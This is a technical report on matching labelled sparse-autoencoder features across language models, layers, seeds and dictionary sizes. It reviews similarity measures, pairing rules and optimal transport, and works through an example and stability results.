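# Matching labelled features across language models, layers and dictionary sizes

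## Sparse autoencoders, feature labels and why matching is needed

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rewrites the internal activity of a language model as a sum of a few learned parts, called features. Researchers use SAEs in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out how trained networks compute their outputs. A second language model usually writes a short label for each feature, such as "text in Korean", so that people can search the features by meaning. These labels apply to only one SAE, because training another, on the same model or its successor, produces features in a new order and often with different boundaries. Feature matching is the search for pairs of features, one from each SAE, that serve the same function. Good matches could let researchers transfer labels from the old SAE to the new one instead of labelling every feature again.

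### Activations, layers and neurons

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a list of numbers for each token, called the activation vector. *Qwen-Scope* (Qwen Team, 2026), a report on a public collection of SAEs, gives the vector's length as 2,048 in Qwen3-1.7B, one of Alibaba's smaller open models. The model passes the vectors through a stack of layers, 28 in this model. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from other tokens, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) part, which works on each token separately. Both add their results to the vector, and the running total is called the residual stream. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) describes it as the bottleneck between earlier layers and all later ones. A single attention or MLP part typically supplies only a small fraction of the total, so the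 vectors after layers 11 and 12, for example, have a lot in common.

Labelling individual neurons, the single units inside a layer, works badly because one neuron can respond to several unrelated kinds of text. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* describes a neuron in a small language model that is active on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. No short description covers all of these. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic, and the usual explanation is the superposition hypothesis. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) summarises the hypothesis as the claim that a network represents far more features than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions in the same space. A feature here is a property of the input or the output that the model represents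 internally, and a direction is a fixed pattern across all the entries of the vector.

### How an SAE splits a vector

If features are directions, a tool for finding directions should give better units to label than neurons do. An SAE takes an activation vector x and computes M numbers from it, where M is much larger than the length of x:

f(x) = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

This is the encoder. The decoder then builds an approximation of x as a weighted sum:

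x̂ = f₁(x) d₁ + f₂(x) d₂ + … + f_M(x) d_M + b_dec

W_enc is a matrix of learned weights, and b_enc and b_dec are learned constants. The number fᵢ(x) is the activation of latent i on the given token, and the vector dᵢ, column i of the decoder matrix W_dec, is its decoder direction. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues, 2026) defines a latent as the pair of its activation function fᵢ and its direction dᵢ, so any matching method has two different things to compare. The full set of latents is the dictionary, and M is its size, or width.

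Training reduces the squared distance between x and x̂ while keeping most of the activations at zero. The function σ largely determines which activations are nonzero. A ReLU SAE sets negative values to zero and is trained with a penalty on the total activation, which keeps the number of active latents small but also shrinks their values. A TopK SAE keeps the K largest values on each token and zeroes the rest. A JumpReLU SAE learns a separate threshold for each latent and zeroes any value below it, so the number of active latents can vary from token to token. Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's collection of SAEs, uses JumpReLU. Qwen-Scope uses TopK with K at 50 or 100, out of at least 32,000 latents.

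This objective does not require each latent to correspond to one feature. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) stress in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* that it rewards reconstruction and sparsity, and that recovering a particular underlying structure is a separate matter. This report therefore distinguishes "latent" from "feature" throughout, because a latent may or may not capture one feature.

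### Writing a label and testing it

Several later studies reuse the labelling procedure that Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) describe in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*. The team ran 10 million tokens through the model and its SAE and recorded where each latent was active and how strongly. For each latent, they then picked 40 passages of 32 tokens, marked the tokens where it was active, and asked the language model Llama 3.1 70B what the passages had in common. One latent was active in phrases such as "will return to" and "were forced to retreat", and its label described prepositions and verbs of directional movement, often with a sense of return or reversal.

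The last step is to test the label on other passages, some of which activate the latent and some of which do not. A language model receives the label and the passages without the activations. In detection scoring, it predicts whether each passage activates the latent. In fuzzing, it predicts whether the marked tokens in a passage are the ones that activate the latent. In the older simulation scoring, it predicts the activation strength at every token, and the score is the correlation between these predictions and the true activations. Simulation scoring takes more compute.

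A latent's label depends on which passages are used to write it. Paulo and colleagues found that using only the strongest activations often gives a precise label that misses the latent's weaker activations, while sampling evenly from strong to weak can give a label too broad to mean much. Two latents that behave the same way could therefore get different labels, and agreement between labels is weak evidence of agreement between latents. Some latents cannot be labelled this way at all. In SAEs of 131,000 latents for Gemma 2 9B, an average of 15 per cent per layer never activated in the 10 million tokens, though that share fell when the passages were longer. One other latent makes the model more likely to produce words about reputation, but the inputs that activate it have no simple description.

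Even a successful label describes its latent only loosely. Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, scored labels for about 500 latents from each of several SAEs, using 50 activating and 50 non-activating passages per latent. Average detection scores ranged from 67 to 76 per cent, where guessing gives 50. The models had at most about two billion parameters and the SAEs read MLP outputs, so SAEs in larger models or at other locations may do better. Still, a label transferred to a matched latent should be judged against scores like these rather than perfect prediction, because labels often fall well short of that even on their original latents.

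Lamsiyah and colleagues, who reviewed 138 studies, treat a label as a hypothesis. Selected activating examples alone support it weakly. Correct predictions on unseen positive and negative passages support it more strongly, and support is strongest when the label also survives counterexamples and near misses. *SAGE* (2025) adds a test that generates new text from the label and checks whether the latent activates on it. All of these tests apply equally well to a label copied from another feature and a newly written one.

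### Why the numbers do not carry over

Neuronpedia is a public website for browsing latents and their labels. According to *SAEExplainer* (2026), GPT-4o-mini writes the site's default labels. Visitors can go directly to a latent by entering its model, SAE and index. The index alone does not identify a latent, as the decoder equation shows.

The decoder computes a sum, which does not depend on the order of its terms. Suppose we swap latents 512 and 9,000 in a trained SAE by exchanging their rows of W_enc, their entries in b_enc, their columns of W_dec, and their thresholds if the SAE has them. Every reconstruction x̂ and the training loss stay the same, so training does not favour any order. An SAE with M latents has M! (M factorial) equally good orderings. Lieberum and colleagues fill the decoder with random vectors before training, and what the 512th vector becomes depends on the starting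 values of all of them. Latent 512 might respond to Korean text in one SAE and to closing brackets in the next.

A new SAE can order its latents differently, which matching could fully correct, but it can also divide the activations differently, which leaves some latents without an exact counterpart. One latent in a small dictionary may be replaced by several narrower ones in a larger dictionary (splitting), or a general latent may fail to activate where a more specific one has taken over its role (absorption).

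Four changes break the numbering of latents. The mildest is a new random seed, with the same model, layer, dictionary size and training text. The second is a new dictionary size, which also changes the range of the numbers. For example, the Qwen Team uses latent 36,398 for classical Chinese, and a dictionary of 32,768 latents has no latent with that number. The third is a change of layer. Public SAEs mostly cover one layer each, and a given direction need not keep its meaning between layers, even though the residual stream has the same number of entries at each one. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) lists as an open problem whether there are persistent features that could be matched across adjacent layers. The fourth is a new model, where even the number of entries in the vectors may differ, with 2,048 in Qwen3-1.7B and 4,096 in Qwen3-8B. The cosine between decoder directions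 of different sizes is undefined without a map from one space to the other. In practice, a change of model tends to involve the other three changes too.

A common way to keep latent numbers partly comparable is to start training one SAE from another instead of from random vectors. McDougall and colleagues made the SAEs for the chat versions of Gemma 3 by continuing to train the finished base-model SAEs on chat data. Latent 512 of the chat SAE began as latent 512 of the base SAE, so the number keeps some meaning, though further training can still move a latent away from its old label.

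### What relabelling would cost

Public SAE collections are now large enough for matching to matter. The main release of Gemma Scope has more than 400 SAEs with over 30 million latents, or more than 2,000 SAEs counting versions at different sparsity levels. Training them took over a fifth of the compute used to train GPT-3. Its successor, which Google DeepMind (2025) announced in December 2025, covers five sizes of Gemma 3, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, with SAEs at three places in every layer and dictionaries from 16,000 to a million latents. Counting only the SAEs provided for every layer, each base model has more than 1.6 million latents per layer, and including the chat versions doubles that. Qwen-Scope covers every layer of seven models. The sizes listed in *Qwen-Scope* imply a total of 544 SAEs and about 37 million latents.

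Collections of SAEs also overlap. He and colleagues trained SAEs on the instruction-tuned versions of Qwen3-1.7B, 4B and 8B while the Qwen Team was working on SAEs for the base versions of the 1.7B and 8B models. These two model sizes therefore each have two sets of SAEs, one for each version, with no shared feature numbering.

In their 2024 labelling study, Paulo and colleagues put the cost of writing labels at 200 dollars per million latents. At that rate, labelling all of Qwen-Scope would cost about 7,400 dollars, which is little compared with the cost of training the SAEs. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) reports a much higher cost with the same pipeline, about 50 dollars for 540 latents, of which 5 went on writing the labels and 45 on scoring them. At those rates, Qwen-Scope would cost roughly 345,000 dollars for writing and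 3.1 million for scoring. The two writing costs differ by a factor of more than 40, so neither is safe to extrapolate without knowing the labelling model and the length of the prompts. It does seem clear that checking labels can cost more than writing them, and a copied label needs checking too.

A newer relabelling method also competes with matching. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) fine-tunes a language model to produce a label directly from a decoder direction, without activating text. The paper reports that the method works on new SAE dictionaries without further training, and on SAEs of other language models through small adapters. However, the tests were mainly on Gemma and measured agreement with reference labels rather than correctness. If the method works more widely, reusing labels through matching will save less.

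Applications built on an SAE's latents, like its labels, don't automatically carry over to a new SAE. The Qwen Team built a toxicity classifier on selected latents and used others to stop a model from switching to Chinese partway through an English answer. These applications depend on specific latent indices, so without a match, somebody has to find the right latents again in the new SAE.

### Matching before SAEs

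The problem is older than SAEs, because the neurons of any network are also in an arbitrary order. In *Convergent Learning*, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) trained four image classifiers with the same architecture from different random initialisations. All four reached between 58.6 and 58.9 per cent accuracy. To find out whether the networks had learned the same things, Li and colleagues ran them on the same images and correlated the activations of every unit in one network with those of every unit in another.

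Li and colleagues paired units under two rules. The first gave each unit its best partner, even if several units shared the same one. The second was a one-to-one assignment that used each unit once and maximised the total correlation. For most units in the first layer the two rules agreed, and the best pairs had correlations near 1. For the worst-matched units, even the best available partner had a correlation of only about 0.3, so one network had learned something that no single unit of the other had. Where the rules disagreed, the one-to-one pairing was often much worse. Li and colleagues suggested that this could happen if, for example, one network had six units for human faces and the other had five. Five pairs would match well, but the sixth unit would have to take an almost unrelated partner. The same problem can arise when matching SAEs of different sizes.

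In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (October 2023) extended the question from neurons to SAE latents by comparing latents from two small transformers, the type of network behind current language models. According to Anthropic's short notice of the paper, also titled *Towards monosemanticity*, the SAE decomposed a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 units. Li and colleagues had varied only the network's random start, whereas Bricken and colleagues trained both a transformer and an SAE for each side of the comparison. A latent without a counterpart could therefore mean that the second transformer never learned the feature, or that the second SAE divided it up differently. Separating these explanations requires holding the language model fixed and retraining only the SAE.

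## What it means for two latents to match

Comparing two SAEs for the same layer of the same model requires a similarity measure to score every pair of latents and a pairing rule to turn those scores into matches. Changing either one can change the share of latents that match, so a reported share is hard to interpret without knowing both.

### Measures of similarity

Take latent j from dictionary A and latent k from dictionary B, with activations f_j and f_k and decoder directions d_j and d_k. Write E[ ] for an average over the tokens of some text. The cheapest measure is the decoder cosine:

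s_dec(j, k) = (d_j · d_k) / (‖d_j‖ ‖d_k‖)

The decoder cosine is 1 when both latents add the same direction to the reconstruction, 0 when the directions are perpendicular and −1 when they are opposite. Computing it requires only the SAEs' weights, but the two directions must lie in the same activation space. *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models* (Laptev, Balagansky et al., 2025) matches latents across layers this way. It could not include Gemma Scope's attention SAEs because their input vectors have 2,048 entries, while those of the same model's MLP and residual-stream SAEs have 2,304. Applying the same formula to the rows of W_enc gives an encoder cosine, which compares what two latents read from the vector instead of what they add to it.

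Some researchers, such as Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) in *Position*, use the absolute value of the cosine, so two opposite directions count as a perfect match. But SAE activations are never negative, so two such latents always push the reconstruction in opposite directions.

Activation measures compare when two latents are active. Pearson correlation, which Li and colleagues used for neurons, subtracts each latent's average first (σ is the standard deviation):

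r(j, k) = (E[f_j f_k] − E[f_j] E[f_k]) / (σ_j σ_k)

Uncentred co-activation leaves the averages in:

ρ(j, k) = E[f_j f_k] / √(E[f_j²] E[f_k²])

Because activations are never negative, ρ runs from 0 (never active on the same token) to 1 (proportional on every token). Co-activation and Pearson correlation differ mainly for latents that are active often. If two unrelated latents are each active, with strength 1, on a share p of tokens, their Pearson correlation is 0 and their co-activation is p. The difference is only 0.001 for latents active on one token in a thousand, but 0.5 for latents active on half of tokens. In SAEs with 64 latents, 16 active on each token, Suvorikova and colleagues got an average of 0.57 from co-activation and 0.48 from Pearson correlation under the same pairing rule.

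Both activation measures work without a shared activation space, but they need a large sample of the same text, with tokens that line up. A latent that is active once in a million tokens is active only about ten times in a sample of ten million.

Causal similarity compares what happens to the output when each latent is removed. Let G be the rest of the model, from the vector x to the scores for the next token. Removing latent j changes the output by

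e_j(x) = G(x − f_j(x) d_j) − G(x)

and the similarity of two latents is the cosine between their changes, taken over the whole text:

s_caus(j, k) = E[e_j · e_k] / √(E[‖e_j‖²] E[‖e_k‖²])

This takes an extra run of the later layers for every latent removed, on every passage where it is active.

Label agreement has no standard formula. One option is to embed both labels with a text-embedding model and take the cosine of the two vectors. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) lists the labels for some pairs of latents. In a pair with a similarity of 0.97, both labels describe adverbs of frequency. In a pair with a similarity of 0.10, one label describes country names in Supreme Court citations and the other describes characters inside longer, often non-English words. Paulo and Belrose chose low-similarity pairs in which the second label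 scored badly, so selection explains part of the contrast. Label agreement also requires labelling both SAEs, which matching should make unnecessary.

| Measure | What it compares | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Decoder cosine | directions added to the reconstruction | weights alone; a shared activation space |
| Pearson correlation, co-activation | activations on each token | both SAEs run on the same text |
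| Causal similarity | changes in the output | the same text and extra model runs; a shared output space |
| Label agreement | written descriptions | a label for each latent |

### Why direction and activation can disagree

Suvorikova and colleagues prove that decoder cosine and co-activation do not constrain each other, even when the reconstruction is perfect. Suppose every activation vector is x = z g, where g is a fixed unit vector and the strength z varies from token to token. One latent takes the value z when z is at most 2, another does so when z is above 2, and each is 0 otherwise. Both have decoder direction g. Together they reconstruct every vector exactly, their decoder cosine is 1, and their co-activation is 0 because they are never active together.

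For the reverse case, let x = z (g₁ + g₂), with g₁ and g₂ perpendicular. Two latents both take the value z, one with direction g₁ and the other with g₂. The reconstruction is again exact, but the decoder cosine is 0 and the co-activation is 1. Both constructions work because reconstruction fixes only the sum of the latents' contributions, not how that sum is divided among tokens or directions.

The proof has two limits. First, it places both latents in one dictionary, so a second, identical dictionary would contain a perfect partner for each, and most rules would find it. The proof shows that one score can't be inferred from the other, but not that the best matches would differ. Second, the first construction allows any activation function, but a ReLU or JumpReLU encoder whose only input is z cannot produce a latent that rises with z and then drops to zero. The worked example below removes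 both limits.

In trained SAEs, the measures tend to agree. Paulo and Belrose found that encoder and decoder cosines were strongly correlated across matched pairs. Laptev and colleagues compared decoder cosine with joint activation in Gemma 2 2B and concluded that decoder cosine is a good proxy for shared meaning and function.

### Causal similarity as a product

If removing a latent changes x only slightly, calculus gives an approximation. The Jacobian J is the matrix of rates at which each output score changes with each entry of x, so

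e_j(x) ≈ −f_j(x) J d_j

Now assume that J is the same for every x. The average of e_j · e_k is then E[f_j f_k] multiplied by (J d_j · J d_k), because only the activations vary from token to token. The denominator separates in the same way, which leaves

s_caus(j, k) ≈ ρ(j, k) × cos(J d_j, J d_k)

Causal similarity is co-activation times the cosine between the two directions after the rest of the model has transformed them. Since a cosine has magnitude at most 1, the magnitude of the causal similarity cannot exceed the co-activation. Two latents that rarely activate together therefore cannot score highly on this measure, whatever their directions.

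The transformed cosine can differ greatly from the decoder cosine. J may map two perpendicular directions to the same change in output, which makes the causal similarity equal to the co-activation although the decoder cosine is 0. Suvorikova and colleagues also construct the opposite case, in which the two directions are u + 0.1v and u − 0.1v, where u and v are perpendicular unit vectors. Their decoder cosine is 0.98, but if the later layers pass on only the v components, which have opposite signs, the two latents have opposite effects.

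A real language model breaks both assumptions. Its Jacobian changes with x because the later layers are nonlinear. The bound then holds for a weighted co-activation, in which a token counts for more when the output is sensitive to both latents there. This weighted co-activation can be much larger than ordinary co-activation, for example when two latents overlap on only a few tokens and influence the output only on those tokens. Removing a strongly active latent is also a large change. The first-order effect grows in proportion to the activation, while the error can grow with the square of the activation. The error can be large even if G has zero curvature at the starting point. For G(z) = z + Kz³ at z = 0, the slope is 1 and the curvature is 0, but removing an activation of 1 changes the output by −(1 + K), compared with a first-order estimate of −1.

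Two latents that are never active on the same token have a causal similarity of exactly 0, without any approximation, because removing an inactive latent changes nothing. This assumes that G reads a single token's vector. In a transformer, attention carries information forward, so if latents are removed from a whole passage, removing either of two latents on neighbouring tokens can change the same later prediction.

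Related measurements show that decoder cosine reveals little about a latent's effects. In *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery*, Droste, Adriano and colleagues (2026) studied neighbouring layers of Pythia-160M, a small research model. They looked for cases in which a latent in the residual stream and a latent in the next MLP's output together predict a latent in the residual stream after that MLP. Removing the MLP latent strongly affected the predicted latent in 38,125 cases. In 88 per cent of these, neither earlier latent had a decoder cosine of 0.7 or more with the predicted latent. A partial check on Gemma 3 4B gave 54 per cent. These results are evidence against using decoder cosine as a substitute for causal tests, but they do not give an error rate for matching, because one latent can influence another without representing the same feature.

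### Pairing rules

The nearest-neighbour rule, which Li and colleagues also used, pairs each latent in A with the most similar latent in B. Running it from B to A can give different pairs. The rule pairs a latent in A even if it has no counterpart in B, so it needs a minimum similarity. If a latent has several counterparts, the rule keeps only the most similar one, although Laptev and colleagues also define a version that keeps the top few.

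Two latents are mutual nearest neighbours if each is the other's most similar latent in the other dictionary. Requiring this leaves most latents that lack a counterpart unmatched, though two of them can still be paired at a low similarity. When one latent in A has split into three in B, at most one of the three can match it.

The Hungarian algorithm finds the one-to-one assignment with the highest total similarity. Song and colleagues report the average similarity of the resulting pairs:

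MCC(A, B) = (1/n) × the largest possible sum of |s_dec(j, k)| over n one-to-one pairs

MCC stands for mean correlation coefficient, and n is the size of the smaller dictionary. If the dictionaries are the same size, every latent gets a partner even if none fits, as with the spare face unit in Li and colleagues' image classifiers. If the sizes differ, the surplus latents in the larger dictionary go unmatched, including good copies of a latent that already has a partner. Each match also depends on the rest of the dictionary, because a latent's best partner may be assigned to another latent.

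The choice between nearest-neighbour and Hungarian matching matters more for some SAEs than for others. In the pair that Paulo and Belrose examined, the Hungarian algorithm matched most latents to their nearest neighbours, and the share of pairs above 0.7 was nearly the same under both methods.

Paulo and Belrose then add a stricter condition. They run the assignment once on encoder cosines and once on decoder cosines, and accept a match only if both runs give the same partner and both cosines are at least 0.7. They do this because, where the two runs disagreed, both cosines were usually low. Ahmed, Mohammed and Asilian Bidgoli (2026), in *Med-SegLens*, apply the same rule with a threshold of 0.8 to networks that outline brain tumours in MRI scans. When they swapped latents' activations between two SAEs, the spatial patterns survived for matched latents but broke down for unmatched ones.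 This supports the rule, but the evidence comes from image models, and from separately trained networks whose activation spaces need not line up. The rule correctly leaves a latent unmatched when it has no counterpart. It also usually rejects a latent whose role is shared by several latents in the other SAE, so an unmatched latent need not mean a missing feature.

### Energy-weighted optimal transport

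Under the rules so far, two latents either match or don't. Suvorikova and colleagues propose a graded match, where a latent can correspond partly to one latent and partly to another. Their approach borrows from optimal transport, the mathematics of moving material from one set of places to another at the lowest cost.

Each latent gets a mass equal to its share of the dictionary's total energy, where the energy of latent j is E[f_j²] with its decoder direction scaled to length 1. Call the masses α_j in dictionary A and β_k in dictionary B. Both sets add up to 1. Moving mass from j to k costs

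c_jk = 2 (1 − ρ(j, k))

per unit, from 0 for proportional activations to 2 for latents that are never active together. Decoder cosine or causal similarity can take the place of ρ, and the cost then runs up to 4. A transport plan P is a table of amounts P_jk ≥ 0 in which row j adds up to α_j and column k adds up to β_k. The chosen plan minimises

Σ P_jk c_jk + ε KL(P ‖ αβ)

The second term penalises distance from the plan αβ, which spreads every latent's mass over B in proportion to the β_k. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. The penalty makes the optimal plan unique and easier to compute.

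The total Σ P_jk c_jk measures how far apart the two dictionaries are. The transported fraction T_jk = P_jk / α_j is the share of latent j's mass that goes to latent k. Dividing P_jk by β_k instead gives the share of latent k's mass that comes from j, which may be very different. In one pair of small SAEs, 99 per cent of the mass of a latent for words such as "mom" and "dad" went to a similar latent in the other SAE. That mass made up only 55 per cent of the second latent's total.

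A latent with several counterparts sends part of its mass to each. A latent with none must still send its mass somewhere, so its fractions look normal and only its high average cost shows that it has no counterpart. Suvorikova and colleagues therefore also define the fraction of a latent's mass that goes to partners below a chosen cost. For dictionaries of the same size with equal mass on every latent, the minimum cost as ε approaches 0 is the one that the Hungarian algorithm finds.

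Two things make the fractions harder to interpret. First, co-activation ignores scale, while energy depends on it, so a latent with twice the activation of its perfect partner may have mass left over that must go to worse partners. Second, the fractions depend on the choice of ε. An SAE compared with itself should send each latent's mass back to that latent. In TinyStories-1M, a tiny model trained on children's stories, nearly 100 per cent of the mass did so at ε = 0.10, and 69 per cent at ε = 0.30. In Pythia-160M, the figure was under 30 per cent even at ε = 0.10. A low fraction between two different SAEs could therefore reflect the penalty more than any real disagreement, so a self-comparison should accompany it.

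### A worked example

Suppose a model's activation vectors have three entries. The first is 1 on city names, the second is 1 on words related to France, and the third is 1 on punctuation. The text has eight tokens, three of them French cities. SAE A has one latent for each entry. SAE B has one latent for French cities, one for other cities and one for punctuation.

| Latent | Direction | Paris | Lyon | Lille | Tokyo | Lima | , | . | the |
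|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | (1, 0, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A2 | (0, 1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A3 | (0, 0, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B1 | (1, 1, 0)/√2 | √2 | √2 | √2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B2 | (1, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B3 | (0, 0, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Both SAEs can reconstruct all eight vectors exactly with ordinary ReLU encoders. In SAE A, each encoder row selects one entry. In SAE B, B1 computes √2 times the second entry, B2 computes the first entry minus the second, and B3 selects the third. B2 doesn't activate on French cities because B1 represents them instead, a small example of absorption.

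For A1 and B1, the products of the activations add up to 3√2, or about 4.24. The squares add up to 5 for A1 and to 6 for B1, so the co-activation is 4.24/√30 = 0.77. The other values follow in the same way:

| Pair | Decoder cosine | Encoder cosine | Co-activation | Pearson correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 and B1 | 0.71 | 0 | 0.77 | 0.60 |
| A1 and B2 | 1 | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.45 |
| A2 and B1 | 0.71 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
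| A2 and B2 | 0 | −0.71 | 0 | −0.45 |
| A3 and B3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The nearest neighbour of A1 is B2 by decoder cosine and B1 by either activation measure. By causal similarity, it depends on how the later layers use the vector. If the output is the vector itself, the product formula gives 0.77 × 0.71 = 0.55 for B1 and 0.63 for B2, so B2 is nearest. If the later layers ignore the vector's second entry, B1 rises to 0.77 and is nearest.

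The rules also disagree when co-activation is the only measure. Nearest neighbour matches both A1 and A2 to B1. Mutual nearest neighbour matches A2 with B1 and leaves A1 and B2 unmatched. One-to-one assignment pairs A1 with B2, because that gives a higher total (0.63 + 1 + 1 = 2.63) than the alternative (0.77 + 0 + 1 = 1.77). Requiring encoder and decoder pairings to agree gives three matches at a threshold of 0.7 but only one, A3 with B3, at 0.8.

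For optimal transport, the masses are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 in A and 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 in B. With ε = 0, the plan moves all of A2's mass to B1 and all of A3's mass to B3 at zero cost. It moves 60 per cent of A1's mass to B1 and 40 per cent to B2, for a total cost of 0.28. These fractions equal the shares of French and non-French city tokens, so here the plan describes the change better than matching A1 to any single latent could.

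The eight tokens are not enough to determine which SAE is right, because none of them is a word like "baguette", which is French but not a city. If "baguette" had the vector (0, 1, 0), A would reconstruct it and B would wrongly add a city component. Song and colleagues adapt a general theorem about when the data are enough to determine the dictionary. If two dictionaries exactly reconstruct a rich enough set of vectors with at most k latents active at a time, and each dictionary maps different sets of activations to different vectors, then the two are identical up to order and scale. In that ideal case, every sensible measure would give the same matches. But the set in the theorem has k × C(M, k)² vectors, where M is the dictionary size and C(M, k) is the number of ways to choose k latents from it. For 32,768 latents with 50 active, as in the smaller Qwen-Scope SAEs, that number has more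 than 300 digits. Real SAEs also leave some reconstruction error, so the theorem gives little assurance about them.

### Which measures bear on a label

Most labels describe when a latent is active, so a high decoder cosine between two latents does not guarantee that a label for one fits the other. Suppose B2 inherits the label "city names" from A1 because their decoder cosine is 1. B2 is active on only two of the five tokens where the label predicts activity. If B1 inherits "words to do with France" from A2, the label is right on all eight tokens, even though their decoder cosine is only 0.71.

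Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, found a more extreme form of this failure in a toy model whose true features were known. Bal looked for the latent closest to each of 22 features, ignoring the sign and requiring a cosine of at least 0.90. In a well-trained SAE, 2 of the 22 matched latents never activated when their feature was present. In a poorly trained one, 17 never did, including some with cosines near 1. In some cases, the model stored two features as opposite directions, so a latent for one looked like a perfect match for the other. In other cases, the right latent was repeatedly left out of the K latents allowed to be active. These rates are a poor guide to large SAEs because they come from a toy model. In a published SAE for GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, only 7 of 83 concepts had a close enough match, and 1 of those 7 latents was inactive on its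 concept.

Co-activation is much more directly relevant to the label, but it can hide a large change in scope. If the new latent keeps the old strength on a subset of the old latent's tokens and is inactive elsewhere, ρ is the square root of the subset's share of the old latent's energy. A co-activation of 0.7 can therefore mean that about half of that energy has been lost. The result also holds only for the text used to measure it, since two latents may agree on news articles but differ on code. Because ρ is symmetric, it cannot show whether a label has become too broad or too narrow.

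Some labels describe outputs instead, such as the label for the latent that makes words about reputation more likely. Decoder direction and causal similarity matter more for these labels. In Bal's opposite pairs, a latent that never activated for a feature could still steer the model's output on that feature, because its direction was right apart from the sign.

The most direct way to check a label about inputs is to run the detection test with the old label on the new latent, without measuring how similar the two latents are. Random non-activating passages would make "city names" look accurate for B2, since few of them mention Paris. The test therefore needs to include passages where the old latent was active and the new one is not.

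## Repeating the training with a different random seed

Retraining an SAE with only the random seed changed is the most controlled test of matching. If the training text also arrives in the same order, any latent that does not reappear is missing because of the random starting weights. The experiment therefore shows how much two SAEs differ before anything else is changed.

### How many latents come back

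Paulo and Belrose trained two SAEs with 32,768 latents on the output of the sixth MLP in Pythia-160M. Both saw the same 8 billion tokens of the Pile, a large public text collection, in the same order. Under their strict rule from the previous section (encoder and decoder pairings agree, with both cosines at least 0.7), 42 per cent of the latents had a counterpart. For an MLP in Meta's Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 latents, the share was 30 per cent. The similarities fell into two groups, close pairs and nearly unrelated pairs, which the 0.7 threshold roughly separates.

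The share of latents that appear in only one SAE falls slowly as more SAEs are trained. Paulo and Belrose trained SAEs on Pythia-160M with seven more seeds, and with nine SAEs in total, about 35 per cent of latents still appeared in only one. The curve that best fits the decline levels off above zero, which suggests that every new SAE would have some latents found in no other, although nine seeds are few for such an extrapolation.

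Agreement between seeds also depends on the SAE's settings. In Pythia-160M, agreement fell when Paulo and Belrose increased the dictionary size or the number of active latents, and rose with longer training. The low figure for Llama 3 8B may therefore be due as much to its dictionary, which was four times larger, as to the larger model. On GPT-2, ReLU SAEs agreed more across seeds than TopK SAEs, even at similar sparsity. This helps explain why earlier studies of GPT-2, which used smaller ReLU SAEs, found more than 90 per cent of latents in common.

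### The stability of a single latent

A share for the whole dictionary doesn't say which latents will return. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, estimated this for each latent separately. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on the residual stream after layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents, 64 of them active per token. All 96 saw the same billion tokens in the same order. Taking one SAE as the anchor, they computed for each of its latents

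p̂ᵢ = (number of other SAEs containing a latent with decoder cosine ≥ 0.7 to latent i) / 95

This is a nearest-neighbour rule, but switching to one-to-one assignment gave almost the same set of matched latents. Gerasimov and colleagues call a latent stable if p̂ is at least 0.95 and unstable if it is at most 0.05.

About 52 per cent of latents were stable (p̂ near 1) and 10 per cent were unstable (p̂ near 0). The average p̂ was about 0.75, so a new run should contain about 75 per cent of the anchor latents. This average, rather than the 52 per cent, should be compared with Paulo and Belrose's 42 per cent. It is higher partly because the matching rule is looser, with no test on the encoder, and partly because the model location and dictionary size differ.

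The same team compared types of SAE at this layer. Explained variance is the share of variation in the activation vectors that the reconstruction captures.

| SAE type | Active latents per token | Explained variance | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 62 | 0.833 | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| ReLU | 91 | 0.856 | 0.6% | 76.4% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.8% | 52.2% |
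| TopK | 80 | 0.902 | 11.8% | 49.9% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 0.876 | 2.8% | 71.6% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 0.902 | 3.8% | 60.2% |

HierarchicalTopK trains one dictionary to work at several values of K at once. ReLU SAEs are the most stable, as Paulo and Belrose also found, but they reconstruct less well. Reconstruction doesn't fully explain the stability gap, because the ReLU SAE with 91 active latents has far more stable latents than the TopK SAE with 32 active latents, at nearly equal explained variance. JumpReLU matches the best TopK reconstruction with about a third as many unstable latents. If this holds in larger models, labels for Gemma Scope's JumpReLU SAEs should survive retraining better than labels for Qwen-Scope's TopK SAEs.

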